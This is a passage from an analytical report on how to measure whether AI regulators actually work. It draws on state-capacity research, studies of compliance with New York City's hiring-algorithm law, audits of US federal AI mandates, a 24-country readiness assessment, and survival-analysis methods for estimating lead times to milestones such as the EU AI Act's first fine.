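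Autonomy is the freedom politicians leave to officials, and an agency has more of it when its instructions are few and general. Fukuyama expects performance to improve with autonomy up to a point and then get worse. Officials with too little freedom can only follow detailed rules, while those with too much may set their own goals, as the armed forces of Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy before the world wars. The best amount depends on capacity, since it is safer to give discretion to skilled professionals than to incompetent or corrupt appointees. Autonomy is difficult to measure, and one method, counting political appointees, misses agencies that politicians hamper with contradictory instructions. The AI Office may have a mild form of that problem, because it has to both supervise AI developers and promote the use of AI.

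Fukuyama proposes judging government by capacity and autonomy together, agency by agency. A national average can hide the best and worst parts of a government. In Brazil, for example, researchers measured the capacity of more than 300 federal agencies separately.

### Where the milestones fit

Announcement doesn't fit any of Fukuyama's four measures. Enactment and entry into force give some procedural information, because a law may state how an institution must hire and who may give it orders, but they don't show whether anyone follows those rules. Staffing is a measure of capacity, but the date of the first appointment reveals little about the staff's skill.

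First guidance, first evaluation and first enforcement are outputs in a narrower sense than Fukuyama's, because they are things an institution produces. His outputs include literacy and health, which are outcomes, meaning effects on the world outside the institution. No milestone is an outcome, though first enforcement comes closest because a company sometimes changes its conduct in response.

No milestone marks when an institution becomes autonomous. A statute can grant independence on a particular day, but outsiders may not learn how independent the institution is in practice until it does something that politicians dislike.

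### Isomorphic mimicry

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) studies governments that copy the laws and structures of successful institutions elsewhere without becoming as capable. The paper calls this *isomorphic mimicry*, a term from the sociology of organisations that originated in evolutionary biology (Devpolicy, *Confronting capability traps*). Just as a harmless fly may be safer if it looks like a wasp, an organisation that looks modern may keep its funding and reputation while achieving very little.

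In the Solomon Islands, an international mission paid for a modern courthouse that the courts used only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In India, researchers visited rural schools in 1996 and found 48 per cent of teachers absent. The government launched a national programme in 2001 with bigger budgets, more teachers and more training. When researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48 per cent, although enrolment had risen and many buildings were better.

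These examples suggest that researchers can detect mimicry by measuring the same function before and after a reform, as the researchers did in India, or by scoring an institution's form and practice separately. Mozambique's system for managing public money averaged a B on indicators of legal and formal change but a C on indicators of what officials did. For future reforms, Pritchett and colleagues favour "Cash on Delivery" aid, in which a donor and a government agree on a target, the government decides how to reach it, and the donor pays once a third party has verified the result. The donor pays nothing for new laws or training sessions alone. The measured outcome could still improve for reasons unrelated to the government's work, and Pritchett and colleagues are unsure whether donors will risk appearing to have funded a failure.

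An EU country that named an agency to enforce the AI Act but gave it no staff would fit the description of mimicry. South Korea's grace period fits less well, because mimicry depends on hiding the lack of function and the ministry said openly that it would rarely investigate. An institution can also work despite having an unusual form. The Dutch government, for example, pays for pupils to attend schools of their choice instead of running a large central school system, and Dutch pupils do at least as well as the average for rich countries.

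Pritchett and colleagues also calculated how long weak states would take to catch up with Singapore. On one scale, where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar had reached 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. It had therefore gained at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year, and at that pace the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. On an average of three indicators, the fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years. These calculations assume a constant pace and describe whole states, so they are not forecasts, and a rich country that builds one AI regulator starts with far more capacity. Still, they show that an institution that works can take far longer to build than one that only looks right.

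The paper also warns against "premature load bearing", which means giving a new organisation demanding tasks before it can handle them. The strain can prevent it from learning to do simpler ones. This complicates the case for preparing early, because a young regulator given every duty at once may end up weaker than one that starts with a few.

### The letters experiment

In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Chong, La Porta and colleagues measured whether post offices returned undeliverable letters, a result that depends on little besides the institution. Between December 2010 and February 2011 they posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of the country's five largest cities. Each envelope had a real city and, where available, a real postcode, but the business was invented and so was the street, which was named after an economist or a composer. The envelope also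 had a return address in New Hampshire and a request to send the letter back if it could not be delivered. A post office that worked properly would therefore return every letter.

The design avoids several common problems with comparing governments. All the countries had signed a convention that required them to return such letters within a month, at the expense of the United States. Postal workers could not ask the sender for a bribe, and they had little reason to steal the letters because each envelope held only a single sheet of paper.

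The researchers got 59 per cent of the letters back, but only 35 per cent within 90 days. Twenty-one countries returned all ten letters, including Canada, Norway and Japan but also Uruguay and Algeria. Sixteen returned none, including Russia. High-income countries returned 85 per cent on average and low-income countries 32 per cent.

The average time of 228 days is harder to interpret because the researchers stopped counting on 4 February 2012 and treated every missing letter as if it had arrived that day. Russia's average of 419 days is just the time between posting the letters and the end of the study. Statisticians call a duration *right-censored* when the data end before the event happens, so they know only its minimum length. The time a regulator takes to impose its first fine is also right-censored if it has not yet imposed one.

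Equipment, staff numbers and technology explained about 30 per cent of the variation in output per postal worker. Experts' ratings of how closely each country's bureaucracy matched Weber's model explained roughly another eight percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in the rating, about the difference between India and Japan, was associated with slightly more than double the output per worker. Hiring on merit seemed to matter, while relative public-sector pay had no statistically significant effect. These results give some support to procedural measures, although countries that hire on merit probably differ from others in ways the study didn't control for.

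Chong and colleagues found that countries that returned more letters also tended to have less red tape and higher-rated bureaucracies. They use this to answer the objection that a poor country may have better uses for its postal workers' time than returning misaddressed letters to the United States. If ignoring the letters were a sign of good management, countries that returned fewer should have had better bureaucracies. The experiment therefore seems to measure something real about governments, but a country that is good at returning letters could still be bad at testing AI models.

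Researchers could try a similar experiment on AI regulators by sending the same well-documented complaint to every national authority under the AI Act and recording which ones replied and how quickly. They would probably find any authority that existed only on paper, but would learn much less about how well the others investigate.

### Alive, dead and zombie organisations

Some organisations keep meeting long after they stop making progress. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked for them among 70 international organisations that promote free trade between their members, using data from 1948 to 2013.

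Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* left it out or listed it as inactive. For the others, Gray compared trade among the members with a prediction based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and factors such as a common language or border. An organisation counted as alive if it held at least one meeting that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It counted as a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted. Across the years of the study, about 52 per cent of organisations were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

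The 10 per cent is lower than the share of organisations that eventually die, which *Death of international organizations* puts at more than a third of all intergovernmental organisations created since 1815. In Gray's data an organisation can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade group whose leaders stopped meeting in 1994, became a zombie that year but counted as alive again in 2013.

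Fukuyama's objection to output measures also applies to the trade test, since companies and economic conditions affect trade at least as much as a secretariat does. The test can also miss other useful work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little free trade but later developed what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

Gray also coded every organisation as alive in its founding year, whatever it did. The study can therefore show how organisations decline, but it can't be used to estimate how long a new one takes to start working.

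Gray explains the differences by arguing that organisations stay alive if they can attract good staff and are free to act. As a proxy for staff quality, Gray used the hardship pay that the US State Department gives employees posted to each headquarters city. Organisations in less attractive cities were more likely to be zombies. But the proxy would not capture the AI Office's trouble competing with salaries at AI companies, because Brussels scores zero for hardship.

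### Legal and actual independence

Gray also measured how much autonomy each organisation had in practice, because many treaties grant powers that members don't respect. Researchers who study national regulators similarly distinguish between legal independence, which they can find in a statute, and actual independence from politicians.

Legal independence is easier to compare. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) covered 17 countries and seven sectors, and *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence* (Hanretty and Koop, 2011) collected data on 175 regulators worldwide. Gilardi discusses two reasons a government might give up control. It may want to make its promises more credible by limiting its own power over decisions, or it may fear that a later government with different aims will reverse its policies.

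Politicians may interfere with regulators even when the law forbids it. According to *The independence of regulatory authorities*, statutes only partly determine regulators' autonomy, because regulators also respond to the people and organisations around them. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, point out that the case for independent regulators relies on legal independence leading to actual independence, actual independence improving decisions, and those decisions improving outcomes. Enacting a law does not by itself produce any of these effects.

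Hanretty and Koop estimated the actual independence of agencies in Western Europe from data on the appointment of their chief executives. This is a reasonable measure because a government that can choose or remove a regulator's head at will may not need to give the regulator orders. It could also show changes that budgets don't, such as the American testing centre's loss of three directors. But it can miss other kinds of pressure, such as the threat of American trade retaliation over the AI Office's cases.

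### Estimating capacity from many indicators

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, combined 21 indicators into a single estimate of state capacity for each country and year from 1960 to 2015. The indicators include tax revenue, police numbers, the frequency of censuses and experts' ratings of bureaucracies. They treat capacity as a *latent variable*, something that can't be observed directly but affects things that can. They infer it from the indicators, much as a teacher judges a pupil's ability in mathematics from several imperfect exams.

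For a given country and year, the model is

xₖ = cₖ + λₖy + εₖ

where xₖ is the score on indicator k, y is the country's unobserved capacity, λₖ is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, cₖ is a constant and εₖ is error. If many indicators rise and fall together, the model attributes their shared movement to capacity and treats the rest as error. It can also cope with gaps in the data. The median country had 12 of the 21 indicators in a given year.

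Hanson and Sigman thought state capacity might have three separate dimensions: raising revenue, keeping order by force, and administration. They tried models with one, two and three dimensions, and only the one-dimensional model worked consistently. They take this as a sign that the three abilities support each other. They left out outcomes such as literacy and infant mortality because these depend heavily on economic development and a government may have other priorities.

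The estimate depends on the quality of its indicators. If experts rate a bureaucracy highly because its country is rich, the model may count their shared bias as capacity, and Hanson and Sigman acknowledge a concern of this kind about one of their ratings. For AI, a bigger problem is that the index covers whole countries and is out of date. The data that the Quality of Government Institute downloaded in November 2025 for its *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* end in 2015. Britain's 2015 score might inform expectations of a new British agency, but it is not evidence about the AI Security Institute, which did not exist yet. Researchers could build a similar model for AI institutions from their staff numbers, evaluations and enforcement records, but there are probably too few institutions to estimate it well.

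### Counting work and tracing effects

The main difficulty for all these methods is that outcomes depend on much besides the institution, while inputs and outputs can increase without having any effect. Outcomes are an especially weak measure of how well an institution prevents AI disasters, because the worst ones should be rare. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent a year under a useless regulator and 1 per cent under a good one. If an observer initially thinks the regulator is equally likely to be useless or good, ten years without a disaster should raise the probability that it is good from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

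Inputs are most useful for detecting failure. An institution with no technical staff cannot evaluate a model, and outsiders can often find out that it has none before anything goes wrong. Having plenty of staff and money is much weaker evidence of success, as India's schools illustrate. Outsiders can check procedures just as early, and the letters experiment gives some reason to think that merit-based hiring helps.

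Outputs, such as completed evaluations, are useful measures because an institution has to do work to produce them. But a regulator that politicians judge by its number of information requests can send more of them just to raise the count. The case for measuring autonomy is that a capable institution may work well for years, then give in when a minister or a large developer wants it to drop an inconvenient finding.

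Only outcomes show directly whether the work was worth doing, and Pritchett and colleagues are right that organisations can survive by looking effective if nobody checks them. Fukuyama's objection to measuring outcomes is strong for distant ones such as literacy, but weaker for results that an institution produces more directly, such as the return of a letter. For an AI regulator, a comparable result would be a specific change in a company's conduct soon after the regulator intervened, as in the TikTok Lite case.

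Researchers could plant a fault in a model, give the model to several testing institutes, and record which ones found the fault and how long they took. Unlike the postal workers, the testers would probably know that someone was checking their work, so the results would reflect their best rather than their usual performance.

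## What has been measured about AI rules and regulators

Outsiders have already checked how a few AI rules work in practice, using simpler methods than planted faults. Most searched for documents that a company or government agency should have published. One government auditor went further and repeated some of a regulator's work.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't ban tools found to be biased. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

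The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) late that year, and the law took effect on 1 January 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, was still writing the detailed rules on that date. It had proposed a first version in September 2022, revised it in December after a public hearing, and changed it again after a second hearing in January, according to CIO Dive. It published the final rules in April 2023 and began enforcement on 5 July, so the law was in effect for about six months before the city enforced it. Later accounts often leave out those months. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), for example, gives July 2023 as the date the law took effect.

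Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of 511, mainly leading internship providers and companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes checking each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice. The researchers then removed false positives and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed, which produced two more audits.

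The researchers found audits from 18 of the 391 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both. Leaving out the employers with no vacancies in New York at the time barely changes the result, since 14 of the other 267 had published an audit, also about 5 per cent.

The law applies only to a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, so the study doesn't show that about 95 per cent of these employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision.

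When an employer has no audit on its website, the public cannot tell whether it is obeying the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The employer may not use hiring software, may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept the results private because they looked bad.

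The difficulty is that the compliance rate is a fraction, and the students could estimate only the top of it:

compliance rate = covered employers that comply / all covered employers

The 18 audits would mean that 90 per cent of covered employers had published one if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 9 per cent if it covered 200. Some of the 18 employers may not be covered at all, because a cautious company may publish an audit that the law doesn't require. One employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

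Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, but employers with a comfortable answer were probably more likely to reply. One said that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service also found employers that had backed away from the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. In these cases, a missing audit suggests that the law changed the employer's behavior.

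The published audits can't show whether hiring became fairer, either. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio", which in its simplest form is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, and perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a reason not to publish, because a low ratio could help a plaintiff in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a federal lawsuit could cost much more.

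The study's sample also leans towards employers of graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit they could find, reaching 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. This suggests that more employers were publishing audits, but the two teams searched in different ways, and nobody knows how many audits there should have been.

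### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, could examine the department's own work, which the students could not. The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered the first two years of enforcement and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

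The auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. They also repeated a department review of the bias audits of 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, while the department had found one.

The test calls matter because the department relies on complaints to find violations. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024. After the test calls, it seems at least as likely that complaints were getting lost as that employers were following the rules. Job seekers also have little reason to complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used it.

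The repeated review is better evidence about the regulator than any count of published audits. The department and the auditors judged the same 32 companies, so comparing their results doesn't require an estimate of how many employers the law covers. If all 17 potential violations were real and included the department's one case, the department had caught about 6 per cent of them. But the department or a court might reject some of the 17. The review also provides no evidence about companies that should have published an audit and did not.

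The causes seem fairly ordinary. The department had a workbook for enforcement cases but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also mention incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better complaint handling, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the hiring tools. Only another round of test calls and repeated reviews would show whether these changes worked. There is some reason for doubt, because City & State (2026) reports that the city had carried out only some of the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI by April 2026.

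### Federal agencies and their own AI duties

Governments can also fail to carry out AI rules that apply to themselves. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined two American executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. These promoted AI research and the responsible use of AI by federal agencies, and mostly imposed duties on the government itself.

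The researchers read the three texts line by line and listed 45 things officials had to do, such as publishing a plan or issuing guidance. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence of each. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent of them (at most 17) as done. Around 88 per cent of the agencies that probably had to publish an AI plan under the 2019 order had not done so. Roughly half or more had not published the required inventory of their uses of AI, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

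The lack of a public record was more informative here than in New York. If a law orders an agency to publish a document by a certain date and researchers cannot find it long afterwards, the agency has probably failed to comply. But officials could have completed some of the 45 tasks without leaving a public record, and Lawrence and colleagues accept that they may have missed such actions. It was also not always clear which agencies had to comply. The researchers recommended that future mandates specify which agencies they cover, what counts as AI and how to interpret an agency's failure to respond, and similar advice would have improved New York's law.

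These figures describe the government in late 2022. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reached a similar conclusion to Lawrence and colleagues. Officials had still not created a federal job category for AI specialists or issued guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI.

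Implementation then improved under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Government Accountability Office selected thirteen requirements due in March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies, or 86 per cent, had published a plan for complying with the new rules or a statement that they didn't use AI. By comparison, 5 of 40 agencies, or about 12 per cent, had published the plans that the 2019 order required.

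This looks like a real improvement, although the two groups differ. The 35 agencies were all large and probably had more staff for such work. Wang and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the large agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, compared with only 30 per cent of all 266 agencies.

Naming an officer or publishing a plan is also a modest achievement. Of the officers agencies had named, 89 per cent already had another senior job, often as head of information technology. About two-thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for AI-specific funding. Of 42 agencies that filed plans, 25 said they were developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how they would put safeguards into practice. Lawrence, Cui and Ho wrote in an earlier white paper, "Checking these boxes is not the end itself". President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the good results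 of October 2024 are weak evidence of what agencies do now.

### A readiness assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) extends the search for public records to whole countries. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. A group mainly from Chinese research institutions wrote the assessment as part of a programme led by Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

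Contributors included AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, and SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its new powers. China is one of the 24 countries, and some contributors build products that these rules cover, so they had an interest in the results. The assessment doesn't combine its results into a ranking, and its criteria are public, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the work.

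The assessors answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and grouped them into 22 indicators. On each indicator, they gave the country a tier from S (highest) through A, B and C to D (lowest). They checked the conditions for Tier S first and worked down until the country met a tier's conditions. They treated Tier S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". The tiers depend on particular combinations of answers, not a points total, so a country can't make up for a missing regulator by publishing more strategies.

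For questions about implementation, the assessors look for a record of something that happened, such as an enforcement case or an emergency exercise, because, they say, adopting a rule "is not equivalent to implementation". For example, Indicator 1.2, on coordination and regulation, counts three kinds of output since January 2024: published decisions or meetings of a coordinating body; guidance, reports or enforcement decisions from a regulator; and joint rules or action by several departments.

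| Tier on indicator 1.2 | What the country needs |
| --- | --- |
| S | A coordinating body with documented duties, a regulator with legal powers, a safety institute and all three kinds of output |
| A | A coordinating body and a regulator, plus output from at least one of them; or just one of these bodies, plus published coordination work and joint action |
| B | A coordinating body or a regulator, plus any one kind of output |
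| C | A coordinating body, a regulator or a safety institute |
| D | None of these bodies |

A country with only a safety institute gets Tier C, no matter how many models the institute tests, because tests count under other indicators. Tier A requires outputs, but a single guidance document is enough for a country that has both a coordinating body and a regulator. Even Tier S doesn't require action against a company, since guidance and joint rules would satisfy the conditions.

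The indicator for laws is more lenient. A country can reach Tier B if someone has submitted an AI bill to its legislature. It can reach Tier A if an authority has also investigated a particular AI product, even if that authority is a privacy regulator using a much older law.

About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards and for monitoring risks, and more than half had them for laws and for coordination and regulation. Fewer than 30 per cent had them for:

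- controlling the deployment of AI systems and limiting what they are allowed to do (about a fifth of countries)
- reporting incidents and near misses (about a quarter)
- dividing legal responsibility among developers, providers, users and regulators (about a quarter)
- governing training data, supply chains and open-source models
- recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders
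- sharing information about risks with other countries and holding joint exercises.

The criteria explain part of this gap. A country can reach Tier A for standards by publishing some, joining an international committee and having a work plan. To reach Tier A for deployment control, it must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country whose companies had given it no reason to do so could not qualify, so a lower tier, like an absence of penalties, is hard to interpret. But the deployment control criteria are stricter because they require evidence of use, and they show that far fewer countries could point to an occasion when they had stopped something than had rules and bodies in place.

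The assessment relies on public records, and the assessors enter "No" when they find no evidence. The World Internet Conference warns that an arrangement may exist even if nobody found a record of it. The method therefore favours open governments over secretive ones. Classified American tests of cyberattack capabilities might earn no credit, however good they were. An institution in decline can still earn credit, because work published in 2024 still counted in August 2026. For example, the American testing centre's early reports could help its country's score after the centre had stopped publishing.

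### How each method would judge the same regulator

The four methods would give quite different results for two hypothetical regulators. The first has passed every legal milestone, so its law is in force, all the duties apply and it can impose fines, but it has not yet done any work. The second has the same powers and has issued guidance, but overlooks most violations when it reviews companies.

| Method | Full powers, no work | Guidance issued, poor reviews |
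| --- | --- | --- |
| Search companies' websites, as Wright and colleagues did | Unclear, because companies may comply anyway or have lawful reasons for silence | Unclear, for the same reasons |
| Check the government's own legal duties, as Lawrence and colleagues did | Poor if the law set the regulator tasks with deadlines; otherwise there is nothing to check | Probably good |
| Assign a tier on indicator 1.2, as the World Internet Conference did | Tier C | Tier B, or Tier A if the country also has a coordinating body |
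| Repeat the regulator's work, as the Comptroller did | No work to repeat | Poor |

New York's department resembles the regulator with poor reviews. It wrote detailed rules and examined 32 companies, and much of that would count in its favour in a search of public records. Local Law 144 could have improved the American score on laws, because the World Internet Conference allows local rules to count towards a country's results. A regulator of this kind has the outward signs of capacity that isomorphic mimicry produces, whether or not anyone intended to mislead, and only the Comptroller's method would reliably expose it.

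Repeating a regulator's work is slower, though, and it requires access to the regulator's files. The Cornell students finished their 17-day search four months after enforcement began, while the Comptroller's audit appeared almost two and a half years after. Anyone who wants to know early whether an AI regulator works will probably have to start with weaker evidence. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the Commission, could later repeat a sample of the AI Office's model assessments, but it would have to recruit its own technical experts from the same small pool as the office.

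## Calculating lead times from each milestone

A lead time is a subtraction:

L = e − s

where s is the date of the starting event and e is the date of the endpoint. Anyone with a calendar can do the arithmetic, so when two estimates for the same institution differ, it is usually because their authors chose different dates.

### Choosing the start

An analyst could measure lead time from the first public call for an institution, the formal proposal or the decision to fund it. In Britain, the proposal and the funding decision came together on 24 April 2023, when the government announced its AI taskforce and gave it £100 million, according to Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023). They were far apart in the EU, where the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but did not found the AI Office until January 2024, 33 months later. For the American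 standards body that Hassabis wanted, only the first public call has a date, since no government has formally proposed or funded it.

A call is the earliest of these events and the least reliable, because anyone can make one and it is hard to be sure which call came first. A decision to fund is closer to the start of real work, but a lead time measured from it leaves out the political effort needed to reach that decision, which may be the slowest part. A government that has not yet proposed anything should look at lead times that start at the proposal or earlier.

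Even the proposal date can be the wrong start for a part of a law that was added later. The Commission's proposed AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. On 13 May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, published text that would regulate general-purpose AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Historic Timeline*. The EU gained the power to fine developers of such models 51 months after that date and 63 months after the original proposal. The later start is fairer in one way, because nobody was building a regulator for these models in 2021. But the French text was added to a law that committees and negotiators were already working on, an advantage that a government starting from nothing would not have.

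The British start date has a similar problem. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce's original job was to accelerate the country's own capability in foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. An estimate that starts in April 2023 may therefore include some time when ministers were planning more to build AI than to test it. The institute published its first results about 13 months after the April announcement, 11 months after the taskforce's chair arrived, and 6 months after it launched under its own name.

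Some people prefer to count from a change in the technology. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The AI Act entered into force 20 months after that release, with the power to fine following 44 months after it. These intervals measure how quickly a government reacts rather than how long it takes to build an institution. They leave out the 19 months the EU had already spent working on the Act when ChatGPT appeared.

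### The AI Act's lead times

The table counts from the proposal on 21 April 2021 and rounds completed durations to the nearest month.

| Endpoint | Date | Months from proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 32 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 38 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| First prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Final Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | 51 |
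| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| First formal request for information | 24 August 2026 | 64 |
| First fine under those powers | None by 6 December 2026 | More than 67 |
| High-risk rules, listed areas | 2 December 2027 (scheduled) | 79 |
| High-risk rules, regulated products | 2 August 2028 (scheduled) | 87 |

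Sources disagree about some of these dates, but most of the differences are too small to matter. The Future of Life Institute, for example, puts the political agreement on 9 December, a day later than the date above. The one large error is Agence Europe's date for entry into force, which would increase the lead time from 39 months to 51.

Old forecasts are a more common source of error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 13 March* (2024), drawn up around the day Parliament approved the Act, projected entry into force in May or June and the first prohibitions in December. Both came about two months later, although only formal steps remained. Anyone calculating a lead time should use actual dates and mark those still to come as scheduled, as in the last two rows.

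### Other institutions

A blank in the next table means that the milestone does not apply to that institution or law.

| Institution or law | Start | Months to law in force | Months to first model evaluation | Months until fines are possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | | Less than 10; about 13 to published results | |
| American testing centre | Announced, November 2023 | | 12 or less | |
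| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed, December 2024 | 13 | | About 25 at the earliest, for routine fines |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Passed, late 2021 | About 13 | | About 19 |
| California's SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | 3 | | 3 |

The EU and South Korea have similar lead times when both are counted from the passage of the law. The Council gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, and the EU took 26 months from then to reach the power to fine. South Korea's earliest date for routine fines is 25 months after its law passed. The AI Act's 63-month figure is much longer because it starts when the Commission proposed the law.

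This correction doesn't change California's three-month lead time, which also starts at enactment. That figure still excludes the time legislators spent on the bill before the governor signed it.

### Endpoints that have not happened yet

The Commission had not fined a model developer by 6 December 2026, when Stanciuc reported on its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. The time to a first fine is therefore right-censored, meaning that only its minimum is known. The lead time is more than 67 months and could be much longer. If the Commission moves at the pace of its case against X and issues its first fine at the end of 2028, the lead time will be 92 months.

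It is a mistake to drop institutions that have not reached the milestone just because they have no final lead time. An invented example shows why. Researchers follow five regulators from the day each gains its powers. Three impose a first penalty, after 12, 20 and 30 months. The other two have imposed none when their records end, at 24 and 40 months.

If the researchers drop those two, the remaining lead times are 12, 20 and 30 months, and the median is 20 months. That median is too low because it leaves out the regulators that have waited a long time, including one that has gone twice as long as the median without a penalty.

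Assuming that both acted on the last day of the records is not much better. The five numbers become 12, 20, 24, 30 and 40, with a median of 24. This lets us calculate an average but biases it downwards, as with Chong and colleagues' average for returned letters.

The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates S(t), the share of regulators that have still imposed no penalty by time t:

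S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every month up to t in which a penalty occurs

Here n is the number of regulators that are still under observation and have not yet imposed a penalty just before that month, and d is the number that impose their first penalty during it. A regulator whose observation ends before it imposes a penalty counts towards n until then, and never towards d.

| Month | Event | n just before | Estimated share without a penalty |
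| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | First regulator imposes a penalty | 5 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 20 | Second regulator imposes a penalty | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 24 | Records end for a regulator with no penalty | 3 | 0.6 |
| 30 | Third regulator imposes a penalty | 2 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 40 | Records end for the last regulator | 1 | 0.3 |

The median is 30 months, the first time the share falls to half or below. The regulator that left at 24 months still affects the result, because its two years without a penalty kept the share higher at months 12 and 20.

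A simpler check gives nearly the same result. With five regulators, the median is the time of the third penalty. The first two came at 12 and 20 months. The third is either the one at 30 months or an earlier one from the regulator last observed at 24 months. The median is therefore between 24 and 30 months, so the figure of 20 months obtained by dropping the unfinished cases cannot be right.

Kaplan-Meier assumes that regulators whose records end early are similar to those still under observation, which may not hold. The assumption is reasonable if the records are short only because the regulators are new, but less so if, say, governments have told the newer regulators to go easy on AI companies. The method also can't distinguish a slow regulator from one that will never impose a penalty. In the example, the estimate stops at 0.3, and the data don't show whether the remaining regulators need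 another year or have no intention of fining anyone.

The AI Office is best compared with other regulators at the same age. The duties on new general-purpose models have applied for 16 months, whereas the first fine under the Digital Services Act came about 27 months after that act's duties began.

### Laws that never arrive

Right-censoring concerns events that may still happen, but some events never will, and these tend to disappear from the record. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed harmonising national liability rules for AI, which would have made it easier for people to claim damages, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A list of AI laws in force would include the AI Act but not the liability rules, giving the impression that European AI proposals succeed. It would also omit the stalled American executive order on a self-regulatory organisation.

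Suppose governments propose ten AI laws. Six pass, three of them within three years, and legislators abandon the other four. Someone who studies only the laws that passed will find a median of about three years, and may tell a minister that a new proposal has an even chance of becoming law in that time, when the chance is three in ten.

It is better to keep all ten laws in the denominator, including the four that were abandoned, and report both the probability that a proposal passes and the time taken by those that do. Treating the abandoned laws as censored and applying Kaplan-Meier as before would assume they were as likely to pass as the laws still under negotiation, when a withdrawn proposal has no chance. Reporting both figures for AI institutions would require a list of failed ones, which nobody seems to have compiled. Failures are harder to find than launches because ministers have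 little reason to publicise a cancellation.

### Waiting that lawmakers chose

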